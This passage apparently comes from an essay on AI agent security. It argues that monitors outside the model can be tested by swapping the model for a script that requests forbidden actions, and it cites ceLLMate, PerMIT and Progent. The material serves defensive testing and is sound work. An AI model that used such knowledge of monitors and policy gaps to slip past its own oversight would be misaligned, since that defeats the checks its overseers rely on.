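Defences outside the model have an advantage here because much of the testing needs no persuasive text. A monitor should withstand a model that the attacker controls completely, so a tester can replace the model with a script that requests forbidden actions. Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate this way, and *PerMIT* did something similar for memory. Publishing such a script would give attackers little help in fooling a model, and anyone could rerun it when the agent's tools or harness changed. It might reveal a gap in a policy, but developers can close such gaps. However, scripts can't measure how much useful work the agent still does, or test a component that an attacker has to persuade, such as Progent's policy model.
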